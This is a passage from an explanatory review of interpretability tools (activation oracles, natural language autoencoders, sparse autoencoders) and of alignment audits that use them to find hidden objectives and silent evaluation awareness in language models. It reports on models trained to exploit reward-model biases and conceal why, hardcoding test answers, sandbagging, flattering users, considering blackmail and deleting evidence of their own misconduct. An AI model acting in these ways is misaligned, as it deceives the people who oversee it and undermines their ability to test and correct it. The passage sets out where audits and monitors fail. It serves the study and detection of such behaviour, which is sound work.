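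Beliefs about other people's beliefs have received much less attention. Steele and colleagues used prompts in which Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the model has to say what Anna thinks Ben thinks. Base models mostly gave the real colour. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9% before instruction tuning and 94% after, but the base version reached 99% when the prompt broke the question into two steps. Success can also depend on the type of story. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 88% right on a story of this kind, but only 57% to 65% when the false belief was about an object's location.

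In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a subspace trained on simple beliefs had 90% of its full effect on nested beliefs (beliefs about beliefs), so the model seems to reuse the same slot. The base version of Qwen2.5-14B used a separate router to select the nested belief. The only evidence in these studies of how models handle nested beliefs comes from these two models. A model would need to handle such beliefs to track whether a user suspects it of lying.

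## Can a model's activations be translated into plain language?

To find out how a model tracks a belief, researchers needed carefully matched stories and a hypothesis about what to look for. Two newer methods need less preparation because they use a language model trained to describe activations in English. An activation oracle answers a researcher's question about an activation, while a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes the activation without a specific question. Both can reveal information that is missing from the studied model's output, but their descriptions also contain made-up details.

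### Asking questions about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of four language models to accept activations as part of their input. The prompt contains a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether a film review is positive. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add one activation from the model under study at each placeholder:

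$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Here $h_i$ is the oracle's own activation at placeholder $i$, and $v_i$ is the activation to be explained. The formula rescales $v_i$ to the length of $h_i$, so the oracle receives the direction of $v_i$ but not its original length.

The oracle learns from about a million examples. In some, it answers questions about the instructions a model was following. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest it predicts the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. The researchers know the right answers because they have the original text.

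They also tested the oracles on information that wasn't in the text. They fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, then gave them a sentence containing only a person's name. The oracle had to use the activations to work out facts such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for models without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. Oracles can therefore read some knowledge that exists only in a model's weights, but they were usually wrong on this test.

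Wrong answers can be hard to spot because oracles don't learn to express uncertainty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question shifted their oracles' scores by about 10%. When they asked one oracle to explain a model's response to a question about bypassing electronic locks, the oracle made up a story about a memorable brand name.

An oracle's correct answers can also be misleading. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes to text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs nearby text from the activation and bases its answer on that text. For example, if a prompt contains the words "safety test", an oracle could recover those words and report that the model has detected that it is being tested. An auditor could have learned the same thing by reading the prompt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026)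 proposes using better training conversations and activations from several layers to reduce such problems.

### From activation to text and back

Oracles need training questions with known answers. An NLA can be trained without them, by testing whether the activation can be rebuilt from its description. Slava Chalnev, who developed the idea independently in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, compares it to translating a text into another language and back.

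Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make both parts of an NLA from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer (AV) receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor (AR) sees only the description and produces an activation. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

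In the version for open models, each training step works like this:

1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor turns each one back into an activation.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that gave close reconstructions.
4. Ordinary supervised training moves the reconstructor's outputs closer to the original.

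The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which compares the NLA's error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Anthropic's NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require readable text, and some early runs produced gibberish while their scores improved. The researchers therefore start by training both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text passages, and penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from the style of those summaries. For each summary, they ask Claude to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of the passage. An NLA's descriptions may sound like reports of a model's thoughts partly because they imitate another model's guesses.

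### Reading and changing a rhyme plan

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried their method on the carrot couplet, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. The NLA's description of the line break suggested "rabbit" several times as the ending of a humorous verse. But it also misquoted the first line and mentioned a sentence about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. The researchers recommend reading such descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across tokens. By that standard, "rabbit" is worth investigating and the jacket can be ignored.

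To test the lead, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered Opus 4.6 with the difference at the line break:

$$\Delta = \text{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \text{AR}(z_{\text{original}})$$

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

At strengths $\alpha$ of 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The researchers counted only about half the attempts as successful, and some lines degenerated into phrases like "a mouse in a house of a cat".

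This is evidence of forward planning in a second Claude model, but weaker evidence of backward planning, since "His hunger was like a" fits "mouse" as well as "rabbit". The researchers acknowledge that the steering may also have made "mouse" more likely in general. When they replaced the whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited description, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where Lindsey's team had found the plan. In Opus 4.6, the plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens.

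In another experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt contained code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the NLA's descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, without mentioning odd numbers. Steering with the difference produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector.

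The researchers conclude that the NLA captured the model's belief about the reward. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that the activation affects the choice but argue that it might only represent the task instructions. A representation of the instructions would respond to steering in the same way. The behaviour was also fragile, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

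### Claude Opus 4.6 before release

During the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic used NLAs to investigate odd behaviour that other tests had found. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian even before the point in the message where the word "vodka", the most obvious clue, appeared. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly named the language the model would switch to and rarely named any other.

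The team suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. These support the explanation, but only retraining without them could show that they caused the behaviour.

In another case, the team rigged a code tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. An attribution graph supports their account of where 491 came from, but their interpretation of the references to deception depends on the descriptions.

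### Recognising a test without saying so

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to measure evaluation awareness. In one safety test, the model receives information that an engineer is about to retire it and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and did not mention a test, but an NLA description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

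For each transcript, the researchers described the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's responses and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any description mentioned a test. More than 5% of transcripts showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never said it was being tested. It said so in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail test. The researchers probably made this count after the release audit, because they say they plan to add the check to future audits.

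The 5% threshold is approximate. The researchers based it on ordinary coding sessions, where 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) were counted, both about designing evaluations. With so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Because one description is enough for a transcript to be counted, even rare errors can add up. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, and the errors were independent, about 5% of transcripts would be counted. The method can also miss cases. On the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model stated, apparently because few of the 50 tokens came from the part where the model said so.

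Two further checks gave the expected results. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered measured awareness or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations tried. Steering the model towards or away from awareness raised or lowered the measure accordingly. However, Šekrst and Geld point out that a representation of artificial-looking prompts would pass the same checks, even if the model hadn't inferred that it was being tested. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing evaluations than for estimating how often the model believes it is being tested.

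### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

The main objection to NLAs is that a description can identify an activation without being true. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a description that says an activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to rebuild the activation, training would not correct the second claim if it were false.

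In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers initially trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on false descriptions that they had asked Claude to write. It scored 0.68 for reconstruction, nearly matching the 0.70 of a normal NLA, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible given the text. This may be partly because even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word correctly. An NLA initially trained on only the final paragraph of each normal description, the part about the last word, still scored 0.67.

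In the same study, the researchers added an irrelevant sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every initial description, and training removed it within 100 steps. The objective therefore penalises words that waste space, but it does little to penalise false claims that help identify the activation.

These small NLAs were much less accurate than Anthropic's. Even the normal one made plausible claims only 7.6% of the time, whereas the NLA for Opus 4.6 got 64% of themes, 28% of named entities and 24% of specific details right. But the Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower reconstruction score, 0.61, so the score is a poor measure of accuracy.

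Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether a reconstructor can distinguish true descriptions from false ones by checking which of two descriptions gave a reconstruction closer to the real activation. The correct description did better than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It did better than a version with one false claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", only 60.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 47% to 73%. The sample was small and covered one natural language autoencoder, and the test did not cover claims about the model's intentions.

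Anthropic's own checks were more encouraging. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction, so the two parts don't seem to share a private code. Deleting true claims generally hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the difference was noisy. But these checks on individual claims had the same gap, because they covered only what was in the text, and an auditor mostly wants to know about the model's reasoning.

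More training may not reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, and *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that unsupported details increased. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a reward for true claims about the text during the last 50 training steps, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When they used the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

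Bazzani and Mossing also provide some of the best evidence that NLAs do more than repeat the text. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a writer's native language or age group, or the period of a book. With almost every wording of the question, it did better when given NLA descriptions of a few activations than when given the text itself. But NLAs made less progress on whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, the kind of causal question auditors often need to answer. Performance on that task stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of the researchers' changes to the method helped much.

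### Cost and breadth compared with SAEs

NLAs are expensive to train. The reported figures are for models of different sizes, so they give only a rough idea.

| Method | Model under study | Reported training time |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | Gemma-2-2B | about 12 hours on one graphics processor |
| Activation oracle | Qwen3-8B | 10 hours on one H100 |
| NLA, reinforcement learning only | Gemma-3-27B | 36 hours on 16 H100s |

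The difference in the compute needed to run each method matters more for an audit. An SAE processes an activation with a few simple operations, while an NLA writes about 500 tokens. Describing every activation in a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens of output, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. Bazzani and Mossing reduce the compute by averaging activations over a stretch of text. This can help find something present throughout a passage, such as made-up records, but it dilutes a signal that appears at only one token.

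An NLA can describe a whole situation, such as a Russian speaker writing in English, while an SAE can only identify features from its fixed list. An NLA could also pick up information that isn't stored along a single direction. However, researchers can trace an SAE feature to a specific direction and test it, whereas nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a particular claim in an NLA's description. The verbalizer may also add inferences of its own, and an NLA might miss information that a model can't put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour.

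An auditor may also have to examine several versions of a model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) estimates that training a new verbalizer for each fine-tuned copy would cost more than the audit. Such training may not always be necessary, since *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that existing NLAs still worked on lightly fine-tuned copies, and that reconstruction was noticeably worse only for the largest model tested.

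## Can these tools find a fault planted in a model?

Tools that examine a model's internals can find some planted faults, but in a comparison across 56 models, the most successful methods needed only the text a model produces. Researchers test these tools with auditing games, in which one team trains a fault into a model and investigators search for it without knowing what it is. Because the first team knows the fault, researchers can check whether the investigators were right, which is rarely possible in an audit of a real model.

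### A model with a hidden objective

Sam Marks and colleagues proposed these games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose objective was to get high scores from reward models. A reward model scores a language model's responses during training in place of human judges, and it may have biases that the language model can exploit.

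Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the objective was planted in two stages. The model first trained on text that included documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes or against advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide why it did so. The model also became more likely to act on the biases left out of this second stage, which suggests that it had learned a general aim as well as a set of habits, and an investigator must find that aim to win.

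Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four human teams that played the game succeeded. Four teams are too few to show which tools made the difference. According to Anthropic, interpretability tools could help an investigator win by leading back to the training data behind the odd behaviour. For instance, an investigator might find an SAE feature that is active when the model adds chocolate to a recipe, look up the training texts that activate it most, and find the Oxford study among them. An outside investigator without the training data couldn't look up those texts.

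### Tracing the objective

The Anthropic team that traced the Dallas and carrot prompts also made attribution graphs of this model. Their cross-layer transcoder was trained on data that included the documents about the Oxford study but none of the later chat training. In ordinary text, one of its features was active almost only where the study or its biases came up. But when the team gave the model 100 short questions and statements, the feature was active on all 100 in chat format and on only one without it. The chat training had apparently linked reward-model bias to the model's role as an assistant.

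A feature that is active in every conversation might have no effect on the model's behaviour, so the team suppressed this one and several related features, then measured how often the odd behaviours occurred.

| Behaviour | Did the second stage train it? | Normal rate | Rate after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a rhyme about the poem it has just written | No | 48% | 12% |
| Advising a user who asked about law schools to call 911 | No | 42% | 6% |
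| Advising the same user to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |

The chocolate habit worked differently. When a user asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate", mostly because of features for recipes and herbs that had no connection to reward models. Training had evidently created a separate habit alongside the general aim. The aim still had some influence, though, because pushing the bias features below zero changed the answer to "vegetables".

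These interventions are good evidence that the planted objective affects what the model writes, but much weaker evidence that an auditor could discover the objective, because the team already knew what to look for among the transcoder's 10 million features.

### Letting AI agents investigate

People can't repeat an auditing game once they know which fault was planted. An AI agent can start each run without that knowledge, so researchers can run it repeatedly with different tools and compare its success rates.

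Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave an agent chat access, tools for searching the training data, and interpretability tools. It won the game 13% of the time, and often failed because it stuck to an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. They report that interpretability and searching the training data by meaning were both key to winning. They had used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

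Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could win with an SAE trained on the Oxford documents but failed with one trained without them. This is a serious limitation, because an auditor would already have to suspect what the fault is to choose training texts that contain it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both an SAE and an NLA on general text that left out the Oxford documents. Their investigator was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which didn't know about the original game. To win, it had to show in its report that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented biases in reward models. Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked the model for a recipe, applied the NLA to the response,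 and found a description of the chocolate as a known reward-model bias.

This is a real improvement, though the conditions were favourable in two ways. The researchers trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work on the same model had found a reward-model feature. An NLA trained at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model produced descriptions of particular biases but never of reward models. An auditor examining a new model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the scoring rule to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which they thought the earlier rule had undervalued. That seems reasonable, but it favours tools that produce such evidence.

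The NLA also began as a copy of the suspect model, so it had indirectly learned about the Oxford study. A real auditor could copy the model in the same way. But the NLA's description could mention the study because of what the NLA had already learned, so the auditor would still need to test whether the objective was affecting the response.

When the agents could search the text from the first stage of training, they found the Oxford documents almost immediately and the NLA added nothing. They were less successful when given the data from both stages, because they mostly searched the data from the second stage. The NLA helped in that case, but the SAE didn't reliably help in any setting.

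### Asking for a secret

Activation oracles do better when the investigator already knows what to ask. Karvonen and colleagues tested them on 20 models that each gave hints about a secret word but had been trained never to say it. The oracle received activations from a conversation that didn't contain the word and answered a direct question about the word. It was right 21% of the time, versus 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracle's lead was smaller, 59% to 52%, on another model that followed coded instructions without revealing them.

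The oracles matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three kinds of secret. A black-box method uses only the model's inputs and outputs. In the best one, the investigator simply had the model continue a user's message that began with words such as "The secret is".

The researchers also looked for models that had been trained to give risky advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. They gave the oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after this training. An investigating agent could usually use the oracle to identify the subject of the bad advice. The oracle worked about as well as an existing interpretability method that needed more tuning, and both were slightly better than black-box methods. This approach requires a copy of the model from before the suspect training.

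### AuditBench

A game with one model can't show whether a tool works on faults in general. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and writing code that passes tests by hardcoding the answers. They planted each behaviour by training on either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by showing them good responses alone or by also showing them confessions marked as bad. These combinations gave four versions of each behaviour and 56 models in all.

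The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with a model and use one extra tool, and then it made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

Three of the tools take a model out of its usual role. In text completion, the model continues a passage without a chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's response. For the versions in the table, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts and collected the results.

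| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Text completion | 58.0% |
| User sampling | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | 51.6% |
| Summaries of test conversations by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Only the last of these uses the model's internals. Much of the top three's success came from the second model, since the same techniques scored about 35% when the investigator had to write its own prompts.

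The researchers tried five internal tools: SAEs, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which converts an activation from partway through the model into the output words it would make most likely. Whether these tools helped on average depended on how the researchers had made the model.

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Average effect of an internal tool, compared with chat only |
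|---|---|---|
| Documents | Good responses only | 6.7 points higher |
| Conversations | Good responses only | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Good responses and marked confessions | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | Good responses and marked confessions | 3.8 points lower |

Across all four kinds of model, the gains and losses roughly cancel out because honesty steering did so badly. The reported averages imply that the other four tools together scored about three percentage points above chat alone, far less than the 16 to 22 points gained from the best black-box tools.

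Internal tools made a large difference in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs. With SAE features, it found this in 8, after features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, but in 15 with text completion and 15 with prefilling.

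Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The investigator found this through user sampling, and none of the internal tools helped. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, in effect reproducing its training examples, and the investigator then compared how it treated people from different companies. User sampling is useful for finding planted faults, but it might not work on a fault that didn't come from such examples.

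Black-box methods have also failed in some games. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier game in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

AuditBench's success rates also don't show how often a tool would lead an auditor to accuse a harmless model. Every model in it has a planted fault, and a run with nine wrong guesses and one right one counts as a success. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included harmless models when they tested Anthropic's audit process in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two benign ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, and the sample was so small that a process that caught only half of all saboteurs would still catch all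 three one time in eight.

### Why the right evidence may not help

Some of the AuditBench tools produced informative output when the researchers checked it directly, but didn't make the investigator more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

The investigator often ignored a good tool or used it badly, which was part of the problem. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a second model. When it could prefill a response, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway.

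Tools also distracted the investigator from methods that were working. One planted behaviour was withholding information that users might use to harm animals. The investigator found this in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, but in only 37 with Petri's summaries, because it asked the model fewer questions of its own and spent many of them following up ideas from the summaries. (The summaries did help with a model that deferred to users even when they were wrong, raising the investigator's successes from 17 to 41.) Honesty steering was worse, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

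The hardest step may be getting from a clue to the right hypothesis. For a model that hardcoded the answers to coding tests, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. That is a good clue for someone who already suspects cheating on tests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for hardcoded answers. The investigator also misread a clue in plain text. Petri's summaries described one model becoming more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, which was the planted behaviour, but the investigator took it for sycophancy.

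Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger investigator might make better use of the same evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that how a tool is packaged may matter less as agents improve. But much stronger agents also failed to benefit from internal tools when the behaviour had not been planted.

### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collects odd behaviours that nobody planted. For example, when asked to explain code containing a function called randomNum, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameter names, "max" and "min", had apparently misled the model, since it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

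An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 then read conversations like this one and predicted whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Its predictions were no better when it could also use activation oracles, NLAs or SAEs. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

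Their explanation is that a planted fault tends to show up as something out of place. If a concept such as "moon" is active when nobody has mentioned the moon, an investigator can guess that it is the secret word. But the cause of a natural behaviour is often already visible in the prompt, as the parameter names were. The investigator needs to know that the names caused the mistake, and the tools' output rarely includes this. Of the changes that altered a behaviour, only 0.6% had their causal link explicitly stated in the NLA's output.

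The agent could read activations but not change them, which made the test harder in one respect. It could not use steering or patching, which provide much of the best evidence about causes. Karvonen and colleagues excluded these methods because an agent that could intervene would be running something close to the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. The test also covered only behaviours whose causes can be found by editing the prompt, and auditors have less need of internal tools for those. The researchers argue that failure on these cases is still a bad sign for harder ones.

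How bad a sign it is depends on the kind of fault. If ordinary training accidentally gave a model a lasting aim, that aim might be active in every conversation, as the planted objective was, and could look just as out of place, so the tools would have a reasonable chance of revealing it. They would be less useful if the fault were that the model misreads certain prompts. The auditing games mostly resemble the first case, but none of these studies tested a lasting aim that arose without being planted.

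Planting a fault may also leave unusually clear traces. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training on a narrow task changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, whereas a natural fault might be more spread out. But researchers often train their models to conceal the planted fault, which a model with a natural fault may not do. The published success rates could therefore be too high or too low as estimates for natural faults.

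How often these tools find a planted fault depends on the training method. AuditBench planted the same 14 behaviours in four kinds of model, and the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest kind and 22.2% for the hardest. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also concludes that the training method strongly affects how interpretable a planted fault is. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes measures of how realistic models with planted faults are, and finds that these measures correlate with audit results. It used models trained on medical questions, and warns that researchers could optimise for the measures without making their models more realistic.

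Karvonen and colleagues also questioned how much NLAs had helped explain natural behaviour. They took four published cases, including the replies in Russian from an early Claude Opus 4.6, and described each behaviour to a Claude Opus model without giving the cause. The model could guess all four causes. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, so they may have included helpful details without meaning to. But an auditor could easily run the same check by asking a language model for likely causes before using an NLA.

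## What have internal analyses found in models awaiting release?

Internal analyses of new models have repeatedly found that the models represent being tested or graded without mentioning it, and that they represent some forbidden actions as forbidden while carrying them out. Most of the published evidence comes from the system cards Anthropic releases with its models. Unlike investigators in an auditing game, Anthropic's researchers have no planted fault to check their findings against, so they can't tell how much they missed.

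### How an internal audit works

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model that the company gave only to selected partners, describes a procedure for scanning training transcripts:

1. The researchers choose concepts to look for, such as deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, evaluation awareness and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded).
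2. An automated system builds pairs of contrasting texts for each concept and uses them to find matching SAE features. The researchers add features they have noticed in other transcripts.
3. They regularly sample transcripts from post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and record the highest activation of each feature in each transcript.
4. They flag a transcript if this value would be in the top 1% of a reference set.
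5. A Claude model groups the flagged transcripts. The researchers discard groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction.
6. They read the most worrying of the remaining transcripts themselves.

For some behaviours, the researchers also test whether a feature causes the behaviour. They cut a transcript off just before the bad action, strengthen or weaken the feature, and have the model continue from there many times.

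The number of flagged transcripts is a poor measure of how badly a model behaves, because the cut-off is relative. If the researchers used 50 independent features and the transcripts resembled the reference set, about 40% of transcripts would exceed the cut-off for at least one feature, even if the model did nothing wrong. The procedure therefore relies heavily on later filtering to separate bad transcripts from harmless ones. It also doesn't show how many bad transcripts had no active feature.

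Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the scan revealed, but it never rewarded or penalised the model for its feature activations. This was probably wise, since a model trained to suppress a deception feature might learn to deceive without activating it.

In another approach, called model diffing, researchers compare an early version of the model with a late one and look for the features whose activity has changed most. They don't need a list of concepts to do this. Model diffing led to the main finding about Claude Sonnet 4.5.

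### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the recognition of tests

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 with what it believes was the first pre-release audit of a leading model's internals. The researchers concentrated on evaluation awareness because the model had become more likely during training to say that a scenario looked like a test. Models rarely do anything harmful after saying this. Testers could ignore the responses that mention a test, but that wouldn't help if the model also recognised tests without saying so.

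The researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and compared an early post-training version with the final one. In scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, the features that became more active included ones for fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and discussions of AI safety. For one set of scenarios, the researchers measured feature activity only on the prompts, so the features could not have been responding to the model's own remarks about tests. Activity barely changed on ordinary documents. The lists of the most changed features also included features for word fragments and JavaScript code, so the researchers had to judge which changes were meaningful.

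They also compared models by their outputs. If $\ell$ is the list of scores a model gives to possible next tokens, they sampled from

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}})$$

When $\alpha$ is above zero, this exaggerates the differences between the new model and the old one. An exaggerated Sonnet 4.5 pointed out tests more often and earlier, including in a scenario where the unmodified model hadn't mentioned one. This suggests that Sonnet 4.5 can lean towards recognising a test even when its output doesn't mention one.

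The researchers tested whether this recognition affected behaviour by weakening 14 directions that might represent it. Ten were SAE features. Each of the other four was the difference between the activations for two sentences, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

| Test | Model mentioned a test, no steering | Misconduct, no steering | Highest misconduct rate after weakening a direction | Misconduct by the older Sonnet 4 |
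|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

On the 100 scenarios, weakening any of the directions made the model mention tests less often. Weakening most of them either raised the misconduct rate to between 1% and 5% or left it at zero. Weakening ten random SAE features by the same amount produced no misconduct, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the increases.

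The maximum of 8% to 9% is imprecise. It comes from the most effective of 14 directions, and a rate of 9 in 100 has a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 16%. The maximum didn't exceed Sonnet 4's rate, but the sample is too small to show that the steered model was any better than Sonnet 4. The sabotage test gives clearer evidence of improvement, since even the steered model misbehaved far less often than Sonnet 4.

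In one scenario, the model was working for a company and could delete evidence of its own misconduct during a maintenance period when nobody would log the deletion. It normally refused, without mentioning a test. When the researchers steered it away from "undergoing testing" and towards "having a conversation with a user", it deleted the evidence. This suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested contributed to the refusal. But the steering may have impaired the model's reasoning, because the steered model didn't discuss whether it should delete the evidence, and the unsteered model usually does discuss such decisions when it misbehaves.

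The researchers also checked whether the features predicted behaviour without steering. They sampled ten responses to each of the 100 scenarios from an earlier version of the model, because the final version gave too few responses that didn't mention a test. Among the earlier version's responses that didn't mention one, the activity of four of the features predicted good or bad behaviour slightly better than chance, so natural variation in these features explains only a little of the variation in behaviour.

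Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to it recognising when it was being tested.

### Why the steering results are hard to interpret

Weakening one of these directions may make a scenario seem real, but it may also make the model worse at noticing fraud. Suppose a user asks a deployed model to approve a forged invoice. A feature for "fake or suspicious content" should be active because the invoice is fake. Weakening that feature could lead the model to approve the invoice because it no longer noticed the forgery, whether or not it had suspected a test. The same effect could partly explain the extra misconduct in the experiments.

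Anthropic's researchers considered a version of this objection, in which a direction mixes evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour. They thought it less likely because the sentence pairs don't mention good or bad conduct and the features don't seem to encode ethics. This answers the objection for directions that directly represent ethics, but not for the invoice example, where suspicion itself is useful.

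Steering may also fail to remove the model's awareness that it is being tested. When the researchers later repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, the model almost stopped mentioning tests in a blackmail scenario, but descriptions of its activations still referred to tests fairly often. The experiment could understate the effect of awareness if some of it remains, and would overstate the effect if steering also reduces useful suspicion. The 8% to 9% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in similar situations outside a test.

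A further problem is that the researchers adjusted the steering strength by hand to produce the largest visible effects without making the output incoherent. They gave the SAE features and the random features the same length but did not standardise the directions taken from sentence pairs, so the random features are a weaker control for those directions.

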